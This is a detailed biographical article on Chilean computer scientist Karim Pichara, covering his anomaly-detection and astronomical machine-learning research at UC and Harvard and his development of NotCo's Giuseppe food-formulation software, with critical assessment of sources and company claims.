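# Karim Pichara: Chilean computer scientist and co-founder of NotCo

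## Education, doctoral research and university posts

Karim Pichara Baksai is a Chilean computer scientist who works on machine learning, in which software finds patterns in example data instead of following rules written by a programmer. At the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile (UC), in Santiago, he applied machine learning to astronomy. He is more widely known as a co-founder and the chief technology officer of The Not Company (NotCo), a food technology company. According to CompassList's founder profile *Karim Pichara*, the company dates from November 2015, and Pichara led the development of Giuseppe, its software for designing plant-based versions of animal foods.

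Pichara took all three of his degrees at UC: industrial civil engineering with a specialism in computing, then a master's and a doctorate in computer science. ("Civil" in a Chilean engineering title marks a long professional degree in any branch of engineering.) The university's Department of Computer Science (DCC) listed the degrees, without dates, in a mid-2024 notice about a talk he gave there. His publications are a better guide to the period. In 2008 and 2011 he published two papers on anomaly detection with Álvaro Soto, a DCC professor. Soto also co-founded and led the company Zippedi, according to the researcher portal of ANID, Chile's national research agency. He may well have supervised Pichara's doctorate, but shared authorship doesn't establish that.

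### Finding the anomalies that matter

Anomaly detection means finding the few items in a data set that do not fit the pattern of the rest, such as a fraudulent payment, a faulty product or an unfamiliar kind of star. The most common tool in machine learning, the classifier, is not well suited to this. A classifier is a program that assigns each item to one of several categories. *An improved quasar detection method in EROS-2 and MACHO LMC datasets* (Pichara, Protopapas and colleagues, 2013) describes it as learning to predict a category from a set of other variables. To do that it needs correctly labelled examples, and a bank looking for a new kind of fraud has none.

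Soto had already tried to detect anomalies without labels. Cansado and Soto (2008), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Large Databases Using Bayesian Networks*, built a program that modelled normal records and picked out improbable ones, and tested it on databases from manufacturing and astronomy. The program produced a great many false alarms because improbable records often have nothing wrong with them. An unusual transaction, for example, may be legal. Pichara, Soto and Araneda (2008), in *Detection of Anomalies in Large Datasets Using an Active Learning Scheme*, a paper for a conference in Lisbon that October, added a human expert. They used active learning, in which the program chooses which items the expert should label next, so that each answer narrows the search. Pichara and Soto (2011) developed the idea into a journal article, *Active Learning and Subspace Clustering for Anomaly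 Detection*, with the same three-step structure.

The method starts with a Bayesian network, a model of how variables depend on one another. Each variable has "parents", the variables that directly influence it, and the probability of a whole record is the product of one factor per variable:

P(x) = p(x₁ | parents of x₁) × p(x₂ | parents of x₂) × … × p(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Pichara and Protopapas (2013) later explained in *Automatic Classification of Variable Stars in Catalogs with missing data* that factoring the joint distribution helps because each factor involves only a few variables and is therefore much easier to estimate than the full distribution.

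As an invented example, suppose a bank stores three facts about each card payment: the type of shop, whether the amount was large or small, and whether the customer was at home or abroad. In the network, the amount depends on the shop, and the location is independent of both. The probability of a small payment at a grocer's at home is then 0.4 (the share of payments that go to grocers) × 0.999 (the share of those that are small) × 0.95 (the share of all payments made at home), or about 0.38. The probability is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.00025, for a large payment at a jeweller's abroad, and 0.4 × 0.001 × 0.95, or 0.00038, for a large payment at a grocer's at home.

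Both large payments are at least 900 times less likely than the ordinary one, so both go on the list of candidates. But the jewellery might be a honeymoon present, while the grocer's payment might be one of dozens that a gang has run through a few complicit shops. An investigator starting with the least likely record would then reach the jewellery payment before the fraudulent one. Pichara, Soto and Araneda found that the true anomalies usually lay among the 5 to 10 per cent of records with the lowest probability, which is still far too many to read in a large database.

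The next step selects the relevant dimensions, on the assumption that interesting anomalies come in types. Frauds of one kind resemble one another in a few attributes and may differ in everything else, so they form small clusters that are visible only when one looks at those few attributes (a "subspace" of the data). In the 2008 version, the researchers fitted a second Bayesian network to the candidates alone, because anomalies are too rare to have much effect on a network of the whole database. Each factor of the new network became a bucket. A record went into a bucket if its value for that factor exceeded the average of all the above-average values among the candidates. One record could go into several buckets.

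In the bank example, large payments to grocers are very rare overall but common among the suspicious payments. The factor for amount given shop, tiny in the original network, is now high, and the gang's payments collect in that bucket. The program looks for microclusters within each bucket by fitting a Gaussian mixture model to only that bucket's own attributes. This model describes data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds. The 2011 article instead uses a subspace clustering technique that looks for dense regions in otherwise sparse data.

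Then the expert comes in. The program picks a bucket at random, then a microcluster within it, then a record, with a bias towards the records that the original network found strangest. The expert answers whether the record is a relevant anomaly, and the answer changes the odds for the next draw. The rule for changing them is a Pólya urn, after the textbook exercise in which one draws a coloured ball and returns it along with another of the same colour. If the bank has two buckets with one ball each, the grocer bucket starts with a chance of 1/2. One confirmed fraud from it raises the chance to 2/3, and another to 3/4. A "no" works the other way. The same updating goes on among the microclusters inside each bucket, so the questions drift towards the gang and away from the honeymooners. (The Dirichlet distribution in the paper's full title is the standard way to express uncertainty about proportions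 like these.)

The largest test in the 2008 paper used 90,000 artificial records with ten attributes, to which the researchers added 2,000 anomalies, 400 in each of five subspaces. The program had found around 90 per cent of the anomalies by the time the expert had seen 2 per cent of the database. On these rounded figures, about 1,800 of the 1,840 records the expert saw were real anomalies. Much of this result was due to the original network. The baseline in these tests was the investigator's list described above, with the least likely records first, and active learning improved on its detection rate by 25 per cent.

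The active learning program's advantage over the baseline grew as noise increased. Pichara, Soto and Araneda added random records to a database of 15,000 records with 400 simulated frauds, then counted the questions needed to find every fraud. The random records also had low probability, so many of them appeared on the baseline's list. But they didn't form clusters, so the active learning program wasted far fewer questions on them.

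The task was harder with real data. The researchers took 9,000 handwritten digits, each with 16 attributes, from a public repository and treated two of the ten digits, about 2 per cent of the records, as anomalies. The expert had to look at around 20 per cent of the data to find 90 per cent of the anomalies, or roughly one in every eleven records viewed. This was much worse than with the artificial data, but still much better than chance. For one of the two digits, the program found 150 per cent more anomalies than the baseline within the first quarter of the records shown.

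In all of these tests the researchers knew beforehand which records were anomalous, so the figures don't account for a real fraud investigator, who may be slow, unsure or wrong. The 2008 paper ends with a call for more thorough tests on data from other domains. In the abstract of the 2011 article, Pichara and Soto reported that the method correctly identified relevant anomalies in artificial and real data, under noise and where the anomalies followed regular patterns. The last condition matters because the method learns by resemblance, which is little help in finding a one-off anomaly unlike any other.

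Another attraction of the method was that the bucket containing an anomaly also showed which attributes made it odd. A smaller experiment only partly supports this. Anomalies were planted in three known subspaces of an eight-attribute database, and most of those from two of the subspaces landed in buckets with matching attributes. But because the network linked the variables indirectly, almost 20 per cent of the anomalies in attributes 7 and 8 landed in a bucket for attributes 2 and 4, which would have misled an investigator who relied on the bucket's label.

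Nun, Pichara and colleagues (2014) later reviewed both papers in *Supervised detection of anomalous light-curves in massive astronomical catalogs* and made a more basic criticism, that methods of this kind choose their subspaces by rules of thumb and so can miss anomalies in other combinations of attributes. By then Pichara was using a different method to look for anomalies among stars.

### Posts at UC and research centres

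According to CompassList, he began working at UC in 2010. By July 2023 he was a member of the doctoral faculty in computing. The School of Engineering's list of that faculty, *Claustro profesores, área Ciencia de la Computación*, includes him and Soto among its 17 professors and gives his line of research as "ciencia de la informática" (roughly, the science of computing). The list does not include ranks, so it doesn't show whether he was an assistant, associate or full professor.

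The best evidence of Pichara's ties to research centres is the affiliations listed on his papers. In their 2013 paper about missing data, Pichara and Protopapas listed the Milky Way Millennium Nucleus as one of his affiliations. The 2014 paper by Nun and colleagues lists him at the Millennium Institute of Astrophysics (MAS), which is run by six Chilean universities, including UC. MAS began that year, so he was affiliated with it more or less from the start. Universidad Católica's *Millennium Institute of Astrophysics (MAS)* describes the institute's purpose as preparing researchers for astronomy's "Big Data era".

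Six years later, *Scalable End-to-End Recurrent Neural Network for Variable Star Classification* (Becker, Pichara and colleagues, 2020) still listed Pichara at MAS, along with DCC. A third affiliation number beside his name apparently refers to UC's Centro de Astro-Ingeniería, but an error in the numbering makes this uncertain. An affiliation shows that a researcher belonged to an institution in some capacity, but it is not evidence that he led anything there.

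### The Harvard role

Accounts of Pichara's time at Harvard differ. According to the CompassList profile, he was a research associate from 2011, specialising in data mining and machine learning for astronomy, at the "Institute of Applied Computer Science", which appears in the papers as the Institute for Applied Computational Science. DCC UC credits him with "un postgrado en Data Science en Harvard", which would normally mean a course of study.

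The papers suggest that Pichara held a research position at the Harvard institute. He listed it alongside UC as his address on both the missing-data paper and the quasar paper, whose journal version appeared in 2012. He wrote the quasar paper with colleagues including Pavlos Protopapas, a regular co-author who worked at the same institute. The group searched for quasars, the bright cores of distant galaxies, mainly using Odyssey, a Harvard computing cluster. This does not rule out a course in data science as well, and because affiliation lines don't include job titles, he could have been either a postdoctoral researcher or a research associate.

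It is less clear when the position ended. According to CompassList's profile, he was still at Harvard when he co-founded NotCo in November 2015. But his Harvard address is missing from the 2014 paper and again in 2020, while Protopapas still listed his. The collaboration certainly continued after Pichara stopped listing the address. *Uncertain classification of Variable Stars* (2018), a paper from the same research group, acknowledges support from UC, the Harvard institute and Chile's public research fund. The strongest evidence supports a research post from about 2011 to at least 2013, and only the CompassList profile supports a later end date.

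### His present tie to UC

Pichara flew in from the United States in 2024 to speak to students back at the San Joaquín campus. In its news item, DCC UC introduced him as a former student and as NotCo's co-founder and chief technology officer, but did not call him a professor. This is a little odd, because he was on the doctoral faculty list the year before and the department's other news items from those weeks routinely identify its own staff as "académico". The omission suggests that the department no longer thought of him mainly as a colleague. It does not show that he had resigned, since the department might introduce someone on leave, or with a part-time or honorary post, the same way at an event about start-ups.

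There is some evidence that Pichara still has a university post. *A self-regulated convolutional neural network for classifying variable stars* (Pérez-Galarce, Martínez-Palomera and colleagues, May 2025) gives DCC as his only address, while two of his co-authors still listed the astrophysics institute. But scientists often keep the address where they did the work, and a paper can take years to come out. The School of Engineering's research portal also has an undated entry for him, Ingeniería UC's *Karim Elías Pichara*, with a university e-mail address and papers from 2019 to 2023. He was on the doctoral faculty in July 2023 and was still publishing under the department's name almost two years later, but it is unclear whether he holds a paid post there now.

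## Research on machine learning for astronomy

Pichara's astronomy research addressed the problem that telescopes record far more objects than people can inspect, so software has to do nearly all of the sorting. A sky survey photographs the same regions repeatedly, and each object gets a light curve, a record of its brightness over time. Becker and colleagues expected one new telescope in Chile, the Large Synoptic Survey Telescope (since renamed the Vera C. Rubin Observatory), to produce around 15 terabytes of data and alerts for 10 million events every night.

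Many of the interesting objects are variable stars, whose brightness, seen from Earth, changes over time. Some pulsate, while others, called eclipsing binaries, dim when a companion star passes in front of them. RR Lyrae stars are pulsating stars more than 10 billion years old, with 0.6 to 0.8 times the Sun's mass, according to *Sparse logistic regression for RR Lyrae vs binaries classification* (2023). They all have roughly the same true brightness, so astronomers can calculate their distance from their apparent brightness. If a classifier mistakes an eclipsing binary for an RR Lyrae star, the calculated distance will be wrong.

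### From quasars to a library of features

Researchers usually prepare a light curve for a classifier by reducing it to "features", numbers such as its average brightness, the size of its swings and its period. In the quasar search from his time at Harvard, Pichara and colleagues computed 14 features per colour band for about 28 million light curves from the EROS-2 survey and 40 million from MACHO. Three of the features came from a model of random drift, which suits the irregular flicker of quasars. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, and each new forest gave more weight to the objects that earlier ones had misclassified. In tests on known objects, about 90 per cent of those it labelled as quasars were quasars (precision), and it found 86 per cent of all the quasars (recall). The search produced 1,160 new candidates in EROS-2 and 2,551 in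 MACHO. When the researchers compared these with 663 strong candidates from earlier work, 74 per cent matched in MACHO but only 40 per cent in EROS-2, where the light curves were noisier. The 2013 paper with Protopapas on missing data and the 2014 anomaly search followed. In 2015 Protopapas, Pichara and others released FATS (Feature Analysis for Time Series), a free library that computes more than 65 features.

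Features are slow to compute, and a classifier trained on one telescope's features may do badly on another's. Much of the group's work over the next few years addressed these problems. Becker and colleagues later reviewed several attempts: software that built its own features from recurring fragments of light curves (2016), a way of reusing existing classifiers without retraining them (2016), a method for converting features from one survey to another (2017), and a neural network that handled several catalogues at once (2019).

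### Two classifiers for a nightly stream

Becker, Pichara and their co-authors went further in 2020 and dropped the features altogether. Their recurrent neural network works through a light curve in order, one chunk at a time, and carries forward a short list of numbers that summarises everything so far. In the simplest version, the summary h after chunk t is

hₜ = f(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

where xₜ is the new chunk, hₜ₋₁ is the old summary, f is a fixed function that keeps the values in range, and training sets W, U and b. The actual network added "gates" that control how much of the old summary survives. Its input was only the time between successive observations and the change in brightness. When new observations arrive, the network updates the summary without going back to the start of the light curve.

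The researchers tested the network on three surveys against a random forest of 1,000 trees that used 59 FATS features. The percentages in the table are the shares of each kind of star that the two methods classified correctly. (Cepheids are another pulsating type that astronomers use to measure distance.)

| Survey | Stars | RR Lyrae: network / forest | Cepheids: network / forest | Hours to run: network / forest |
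|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGLE-III | 393,103 | 90% / 99% | 72% / 97% | 2.2 / 171.5 |
| Gaia | 200,669 | 98% / 99% | 78% / 76% | 1.3 / 2.6 |
| WISE | 122,148 | 96% / 91% | 34% / 6% | 0.8 / 4.6 |

The paper's abstract describes the network's accuracy as "competitive", which is fair for Gaia but generous for OGLE-III. The two main subtypes of RR Lyrae stars are RRab, which pulsate in their fundamental mode, and RRc, which pulsate in an overtone with a shorter period. In OGLE-III, the network correctly classified only 30 per cent of the RRc stars, compared with 98 per cent for the random forest, and misclassified most of the rest as RRab.

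The forest had an advantage on OGLE-III and Gaia because, as Becker and colleagues pointed out, the labelled stars in those surveys were ones on which features already worked well. For WISE, a noisier infrared survey, they took the labels from other catalogues. The network did much better than the forest on Cepheids and eclipsing binaries in WISE, and on faint stars generally, but it found only 4 per cent of the Mira stars, which vary over many months, against 43 per cent for the forest. Part of the network's gain in speed came from hardware, because it ran on a graphics card and the FATS library ran on ordinary processors.

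In the same period Zorich, Pichara and Protopapas (2019), in *Streaming Classification of Variable Stars*, kept the features but redesigned 14 of them so that software could update them observation by observation. The average is the easiest case:

new average = (N × old average + new value) / (N + 1)

Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, with larger numbers for fainter objects. If a star has averaged magnitude 15.00 over 100 observations and the next reading is 16.01, the software can calculate the new average as (1,500 + 16.01) / 101, or 15.01, without reprocessing the first 100 readings. A program that recalculated from all the readings after every observation would process 500,500 readings in total by the time a star had 1,000 observations.

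Their classifier was also incremental. It described each class with a Gaussian mixture model of two clouds, the kind of model Pichara had used in 2008 to find microclusters, and assigned each star to the most probable class given its features. Each new labelled star should shift the clouds, but nobody knows which cloud the star belongs to. An exact calculation therefore has to track both possibilities for every star, and after 20 stars there are more than a million combinations. To avoid this, the researchers replaced the exact answer after each step with a simpler one that had the same averages and spreads.

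They evaluated the classifier with the F-score, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. On 414,360 stars from OGLE-III, the streaming classifier averaged 0.93, against 0.99 for a random forest with the full FATS features. On 2,092 objects from MACHO, the scores were 0.82 and 0.91. The streaming classifier did slightly better than an existing streaming version of the random forest on all three test sets. Its OGLE-III average was raised by long-period variables, which are easy to recognise in that survey and made up 83 per cent of the stars. For Cepheids it scored 0.57, against 0.96 for the full forest. On the third set, 1,311 stars from the CoRoT satellite, every method did badly and scored 0.00 on long-period variables, perhaps because CoRoT observed each field for six months at most.

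In return, the method computed the OGLE-III features in 12 hours, compared with three days for a single run of FATS. Zorich and colleagues could not finish the run in which FATS recalculated everything as new data came in. That trade-off makes sense for alerts, where astronomers may have only hours to point another telescope at an object, but less so for a permanent catalogue.

### When the training stars are not typical

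Nearly all of these scores come from tests on stars in the same catalogue as the training stars, so they do not show the effect of data shift, which is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is later used on. Suppose that 90 per cent of the stars in a labelled catalogue are bright and well observed and 10 per cent are faint. A classifier gets 98 per cent of the bright stars right but only 60 per cent of the faint ones, whose pulsations are partly lost in noise. Its accuracy on a random sample of the catalogue is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 60, or about 94 per cent. A new telescope then observes deeper into space, and 80 per cent of its stars are faint. The same classifier's accuracy falls to 0.2 × 98 + 0.8 × 60, or about 68 per cent, a drop that the original test did not reveal.

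Pérez-Galarce, Pichara and colleagues (2023), in *Informative regularization for a multi-layer perceptron RR Lyrae classifier under data shift*, traced the problem to the difficulty of seeing faint stars with telescopes and to experts' tendency to label the stars that are easiest to identify. To measure the effect, they used a procedure from their earlier paper, *Informative Bayesian model selection for RR Lyrae star classifiers* (2021). They trained a classifier on a whole OGLE-III catalogue, then split the stars by how hard they were to classify rather than directly by brightness, putting most of the easy ones in a training set of 373,893 and more of the hard ones in a test set of 27,293. RRc stars made up 18 per cent of the RR Lyrae stars in the training set but 31 per cent in the test set.

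An ordinary neural network scored 99.8 per cent on the training set but only 77 to 79 per cent on the test set. About half the test stars were RR Lyrae, and random guessing would have scored 50 per cent. More data of the same kind didn't help. The average test score was 77.4 per cent with 5,000 training stars and 77.5 per cent with 50,000.

To address this, the researchers added existing astronomical knowledge to the training data. An RR Lyrae star has a period between 0.2 and 1.0 days, and its brightness varies by 0.2 to 0.8 magnitudes in the near-infrared band that OGLE mostly used. These ranges hold for both faint and bright stars. The researchers used them to create artificial training examples that were blank except for the period, the size of the brightness variation, or both. They labeled examples just inside the limits (such as a period of 0.95 days) "RR Lyrae" and those just outside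 (such as 1.05 days) "not RR Lyrae". They used 6,000 of each, and kept them close to the limits because covering the whole range took more computing and did not improve the results.

The network might forget the artificial examples as it learned from the real stars, or vice versa, so the researchers divided up its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Weights close to zero had little influence on that output. During the first 50 passes through the data, the researchers assigned these weights to the artificial examples and the rest to the real stars. Training then alternated between the two groups.

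The best version used period and swing together. Over thirty runs with 50,000 training stars, it raised average test accuracy from 77.5 to 80.4 per cent. With smaller training sets, the gain was a little over one point. Dropout and the L1 penalty, two standard methods for stopping a network from memorising its training data, mostly made results worse, which supports the view that memorising was not the main problem. But the best version recovered only about 3 of the 22 points lost, and the F-score rose by only half a point. The researchers also set one parameter partly by looking at test performance, which may have inflated the gain. They presented the work as showing that data shift can seriously mislead a classifier and that a little expert knowledge helps, and the results support both claims.

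Results on a deliberately hard test set give little indication of how far accuracy would fall with a particular new telescope. *Sparse logistic regression for RR Lyrae vs binaries classification* reports that a much simpler classifier reached 85 per cent precision and 96 per cent recall on data from other surveys. It had the narrower task of separating RR Lyrae stars from binaries, but the result suggests that a real change of survey need not reduce accuracy as much as the hard test set did.

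### Planets in front of their stars

Light curves can also reveal planets. A planet dims its star slightly at regular intervals as it crosses in front of it (a "transit"), but eclipsing binaries, variable stars and instrument faults can cause similar dips. In *Distinguishing a planetary transit from false positives*, Salinas, Pichara and colleagues (2023) built a classifier for signals from NASA's TESS satellite, using 720 planet signals and 5,123 false alarms.

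They used a Transformer, a type of neural network first developed for language. Its central operation, self-attention, compares every point in the light curve with every other:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each point has a query (a row of Q), a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V). The better one point's query matches another's key, the more of the other's value goes into the result. The softmax function turns the matches into shares that add up to one, and dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, keeps the shares from becoming too extreme. The network can therefore relate the start of a dip directly to its end. It received a view of the whole orbit, a close-up of the dip and six facts about the star and the transit, such as the star's temperature and the dip's depth. It also received the position of the centre of the light on the detector, because a shift during the dip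 often means that a neighbouring star caused the dip.

The network correctly identified 80 per cent of the planets and 96 per cent of the false alarms, and the paper's main score of 88.0 per cent is the average of the two. Nigraha, an earlier network that the researchers rebuilt and trained on the same data, scored 86.6 per cent and found 77.7 per cent of the planets. A test set contained fewer than 100 planets, so the new network found about two more than Nigraha. Of the 720 objects labelled as planets, 153 were unconfirmed candidates picked out by earlier neural networks, including Nigraha.

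Salinas and her co-authors put more emphasis on seeing which data the network used. Its attention was concentrated at the start and end of the dip in brightness caused by a planet. For eclipsing binaries, it gave extra weight to the dip's depth, which is usually greater than a planet's. Astronomers check the same features by hand. Maps of this attention can help an expert decide which candidates to examine, but they don't show how the network reached its answer.

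### Pichara's part and his collaborators

Pichara was the first author of the quasar and missing-data papers and the second author of the four later papers. He is the only person who appears on all four of the later papers, and all four acknowledge the same Chilean research grant. Salinas and Pérez-Galarce, who were first authors on the 2023 papers, both had national doctoral scholarships. Pichara most likely supervised or directed the work on these four while younger researchers did most of the building and testing, but the papers do not confirm this, as none includes a statement of who did what.

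Protopapas was Pichara's most frequent collaborator, from the quasar search through FATS to both 2020 classifiers, but he did not co-write either 2023 paper. The astronomer Márcio Catelan of UC worked on the recurrent network and data shift. Domingo Mery, a computer scientist at UC, co-wrote both 2023 papers, and the astronomer Rafael Brahm of Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez worked on the planet classifier.

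### Light curve classification since 2023

Pichara's publication list at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile has twelve papers, including four from 2020 and four from 2023, the last year on the list. It omits some papers, including his May 2025 paper with Pérez-Galarce and colleagues.

That paper builds directly on the earlier work on data shift, which used artificial examples with only a period and an amplitude. Here, a second network generates whole artificial light curves, guided by six physical properties of stars from Gaia satellite data. It trains together with the classifier and supplies more examples of the kinds of star that the classifier confuses or has rarely seen. Even so, Pérez-Galarce and colleagues wrote that the field had no definitive solution to biased training data.

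Older methods also remain in use. *Kepler Image-Subtracted Light Curves and Variable Star Catalog of NGC 6819* (2026) lists variable stars in one star cluster. Volunteers and astronomers in the Visual Survey Group looked through the light curves by eye. The catalogue then sorts the stars with a decision tree that rules out classes one after another, and puts unclear cases under "misc". Some of the rules set limits on a star's period, much like the ranges in the 2023 paper on data shift. Astronomers have long known such limits, so the similarity is not evidence that the catalogue drew on Pichara's work.

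## NotCo and its Giuseppe software

Pichara was still classifying stars in 2015 when Matías Muchnick, a young Chilean entrepreneur, asked him whether AI could design food. Muchnick had built a successful vegan mayonnaise brand and now wanted plant-based foods good enough for people who eat meat. He had learned on a course for entrepreneurs at the University of California, Berkeley, that drug companies used AI to find new formulations, and he needed someone who could do the same for recipes. Pichara agreed, and served as NotCo's chief technology officer until November 2026, when he moved to its board.

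### Accounts of the founding

The fullest account of NotCo's origins comes from an investor, SOSV. According to its *NotCo's plant-based foods are on store shelves*, Muchnick walked into Pichara's office in March 2015 expecting a refusal. The two had never met, but seven of Muchnick's friends had studied AI under Pichara. The pair started work on Giuseppe that June. CompassList dates the founding to November 2015, which is consistent with SOSV's account if they formally set up the company then. SOSV also calls Pichara an AI researcher at Harvard at the time of the meeting, which gives some support to CompassList's claim that he was still there in 2015, though both may have relied on the same company biography.

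It is less clear when Pablo Zamora, the third co-founder, joined. Zamora is a biochemist who studied at Universidad de Santiago de Chile. According to an article by the university, Muchnick started the project in January 2015 and Zamora joined before Pichara. Zamora told the university that Muchnick contacted him because of his background, including three years at the food company Mars. The article also says Pichara worked at NASA, which appears to be a mistake, since his papers from those years list UC, Harvard and Chilean astrophysics centres.

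SOSV gives the reverse order. In its account, the first version of Giuseppe lacked data on the plant molecules behind taste, smell and texture, so Muchnick sought out Zamora, then at the University of California, Davis. Zamora recommended Rodrigo Contreras, a professor at the University of Santiago, who later became NotCo's research manager. Pichara's recollection in Green Queen's *NotCo's AI is Revolutionising the Food Industry* (2025) fits this order better. He said that after talking with Muchnick he wrote the first algorithm from whatever data he could find online, with no experience of food. He was describing his own part, so this doesn't settle the order. But in each account Muchnick had the idea and Pichara created the software, and FEN, Universidad de Chile's *FEN Alumnus Matías Muchnick and NotCo Headline Forbes Feature* names Muchnick, Pichara and Zamora as co-founders.

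Pichara's move into business was gradual. In 2016 the founders themselves made, packed and delivered their first commercial product, an egg-free mayonnaise. In 2017 they joined IndieBio, SOSV's programme for biotechnology start-ups in San Francisco. Muchnick stayed there full-time while Pichara travelled back and forth from Santiago.

### How Giuseppe designs a recipe

The founders named the software after Giuseppe Arcimboldo, a 16th-century painter who painted human faces made of fruit and vegetables. NotCo's patents are the best public guide to how it works, although they show what the company wanted to protect, and the software in daily use may differ. The earliest is *Systems and methods to mimic target food items using artificial intelligence* (Pichara, Zamora and colleagues, 2020), an application that NotCo filed in May 2019.

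In this design, each ingredient is represented by a row of numbers, as each star was in Pichara's astronomy research. The numbers cover nutrients such as amino acids, vitamins, fatty acids and sugar, along with physical, chemical and molecular properties. Some come from laboratory techniques such as near-infrared spectroscopy, which identifies substances by the light they absorb. The animal product has the same kind of row, and the software looks for a mixture of plants whose combined row resembles it.

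The software first narrows the list of plants with gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The plants that do most to predict the target's row become candidates. A second method, Lasso regression, then sets the quantities. In its standard form, Lasso chooses the proportions p that make this total as small as possible:

Σⱼ (Tⱼ − Σₖ pₖ Iₖⱼ)² + λ Σₖ |pₖ|

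Here Tⱼ is the amount of feature j in the target, Iₖⱼ is the amount in ingredient k, and pₖ is that ingredient's proportion. The first part measures the mismatch between the recipe and the target. The second part is a penalty that keeps the recipe short by pushing the proportions of the least useful ingredients to exactly zero, and λ sets its strength.

A 240 ml glass of one brand of reduced-fat milk contains 10 g of protein and 14 g of sugar, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *NotCo granted US patent for AI technology* (2021). If the software had to match those two figures exactly using only water, a pea powder that is 80 per cent protein, and pineapple juice that is 10 per cent sugar and otherwise water, it could combine 12.5 g of powder with 140 g of juice and top up the glass with water. More than half of the drink would then be pineapple juice. Pineapple juice has far more vitamin C than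 milk does, so adding vitamin C to the comparison would count against this recipe. With enough features of this kind, the software would have to use much less pineapple.

This invented example also shows the biggest risk in the design, which was to assume that a food with the right chemistry would have roughly the right flavour. On that assumption, training could leave out taste, colour and texture. Pichara told Green Queen that his main assumption was that the data he had collected "could be a proxy for flavour and texture".

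A later patent, *Neural network method of generating food formulas* (Navon, Pichara and colleagues, 2021), replaced the two-stage search with a neural network that takes in 63 features of the target food and outputs proportions for 1,075 possible ingredients. A second program keeps the 20 largest proportions and rescales them. The inventors trained the network on real recipes and on random mixtures, calculating each mixture's features from those of its ingredients. This let them produce as many training examples as they liked without cooking anything. But cooking changes food, so the features of a cooked dish can differ from the weighted average of its ingredients' features. And because the network chooses 1,075 quantities to match only 63 features, many different recipes can fit equally well, and someone has to find out which are edible.

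The 2019 application describes a recurrent neural network that generates cooking instructions for the recipe. Pichara and his colleagues later used the same general type of network on light curves. NotCo trained it on recipes from websites, with labels to separate ingredients from actions. Given a list of ingredients, the network generates a first action, such as heating the oil. It adds that action to the list and uses the longer list to generate the next one, repeating this until it produces a signal to stop.

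### From the kitchen back to the software

A chef then cooks the recipe, as written or with changes, and a panel may taste it. In the application, the tasters comment on colour, flavour and mouthfeel, and the results go into a database with the chef's changes.

NotCo's *Formula and recipe generation with feedback loop*, a patent granted in December 2021, describes how a chef's feedback can influence the next recipe. The chef scores the cooked food from 1 to 5 for saltiness, sweetness, sourness, bitterness and umami. Each scored recipe becomes a training example for a model that predicts flavour from ingredients. When the software proposes another formula, the model estimates its flavour, and the software uses the difference between that estimate and the target's flavour to guide its search. For example, if a trial milk scored 4 for sweetness and real milk scored 2, the search would move towards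 less sweet mixtures. Pichara had used a similar loop with a human expert in his 2008 work on anomalies.

NotCo used this kind of process to develop NotMilk, which it makes with pineapple and cabbage juices. According to *Got Model?*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cooks made prototypes and testers' ratings went back into the system. The company also added vitamins and protein, and tested how well the milk worked in baking and steaming. These tests matter because a drink that resembles milk in a glass can still curdle in coffee. Pichara has said that without the technology NotCo might never have arrived at pineapple and cabbage. That is plausible, since few cooks would think of using cabbage to make milk. It is unclear, though, how much the cooks changed Giuseppe's first proposal.

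### Pichara's part and the food scientists'

Pichara built the first Giuseppe himself. He told Tech Brew, in *The evolution of Giuseppe* (2021), that he began with nutritional, physical and chemical data from papers and websites. The kitchen's only staff member, a chef, cooked whatever the software proposed and suggested improvements.

Giuseppe soon became a team project. SOSV credits Contreras with significant upgrades to the software, and NotCo bought instruments to measure texture, viscosity and acidity. By 2021 more than 20 food scientists and chefs were testing over 100 recipes a month. They also had to adapt each recipe to factory equipment, which can ruin a mixture that works in a kitchen. Pichara described Giuseppe as a tool for this work too. For example, a scientist who wants a crunchier product can measure its texture, set a target and ask the software to rebalance the oil, starch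 and pea protein.

Patent Leaderboard lists 15 US patents that name Pichara as an inventor, granted between 2021 and 2025 under 11 different titles. Their subjects include flavour, food colour, protein structure and the replacement of chemical compounds. Zamora and Muchnick are co-inventors on the patents for the original method, flavour and colour, while most of the others name computing colleagues such as Aadit Patel and Yoav Navon. Isadora Nun, apparently the first author of the 2014 paper on anomalous light curves, is a co-inventor on four. Pichara is not among the eleven inventors on the feedback-loop patent. He can fairly take credit for the original software and for leading its development, but other people at least partly invented the part that learns flavour from chefs' scores.

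### Testing the company's claims

NotCo mainly claims that Giuseppe speeds up product development. According to an editor's note beneath the Tech Brew interview, the company said on its website that improvements to Giuseppe had let it develop a milk product in two months, compared with ten months the first time. But by the time it developed the later product, NotCo also had more staff, better instruments and a working recipe for milk, which should make any food company faster.

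The other figures may not cover the same stages of development. Green Queen contrasted the three to five years that large food companies can take to update a product with three to four months using NotCo's technology. Muchnick gave three to six months for products developed with Kraft Heinz, but he was counting from the brief to a prototype. Pichara had told Tech Brew that a company cannot claim to have a product until it can make it at scale. If the longer figure includes the time needed to get a product into stores and the shorter one ends at a prototype, much of the apparent saving comes from using different endpoints.

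SOSV also describes a proprietary database of more than 300,000 edible plants. That figure is hard to reconcile with the neural network patent, in which the software chooses among 1,075 ingredients and the widest range mentioned goes up to 10,000. The database may well include plants that the recipe software never considers, but the larger number could easily mislead readers about how many ingredients the software searches.

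All of these figures come from NotCo or its investors, and none of these accounts includes an independent comparison with ordinary recipe development. The patents don't provide one either, because an inventor has to show that a method is new, not that it works better than a good food scientist. When Green Queen asked about savings, Pichara said that NotCo had never made the comparison because it had used AI from the start. He also doubted that any number could capture the difference, and said the technology's value lay more in discovery than in cost. That reasonably explains why the company has no figure of its own, but the claim of faster development still has no baseline. In a fair test, two teams would work from the same brief, one with Giuseppe and one without, and tasters would judge the results blind.

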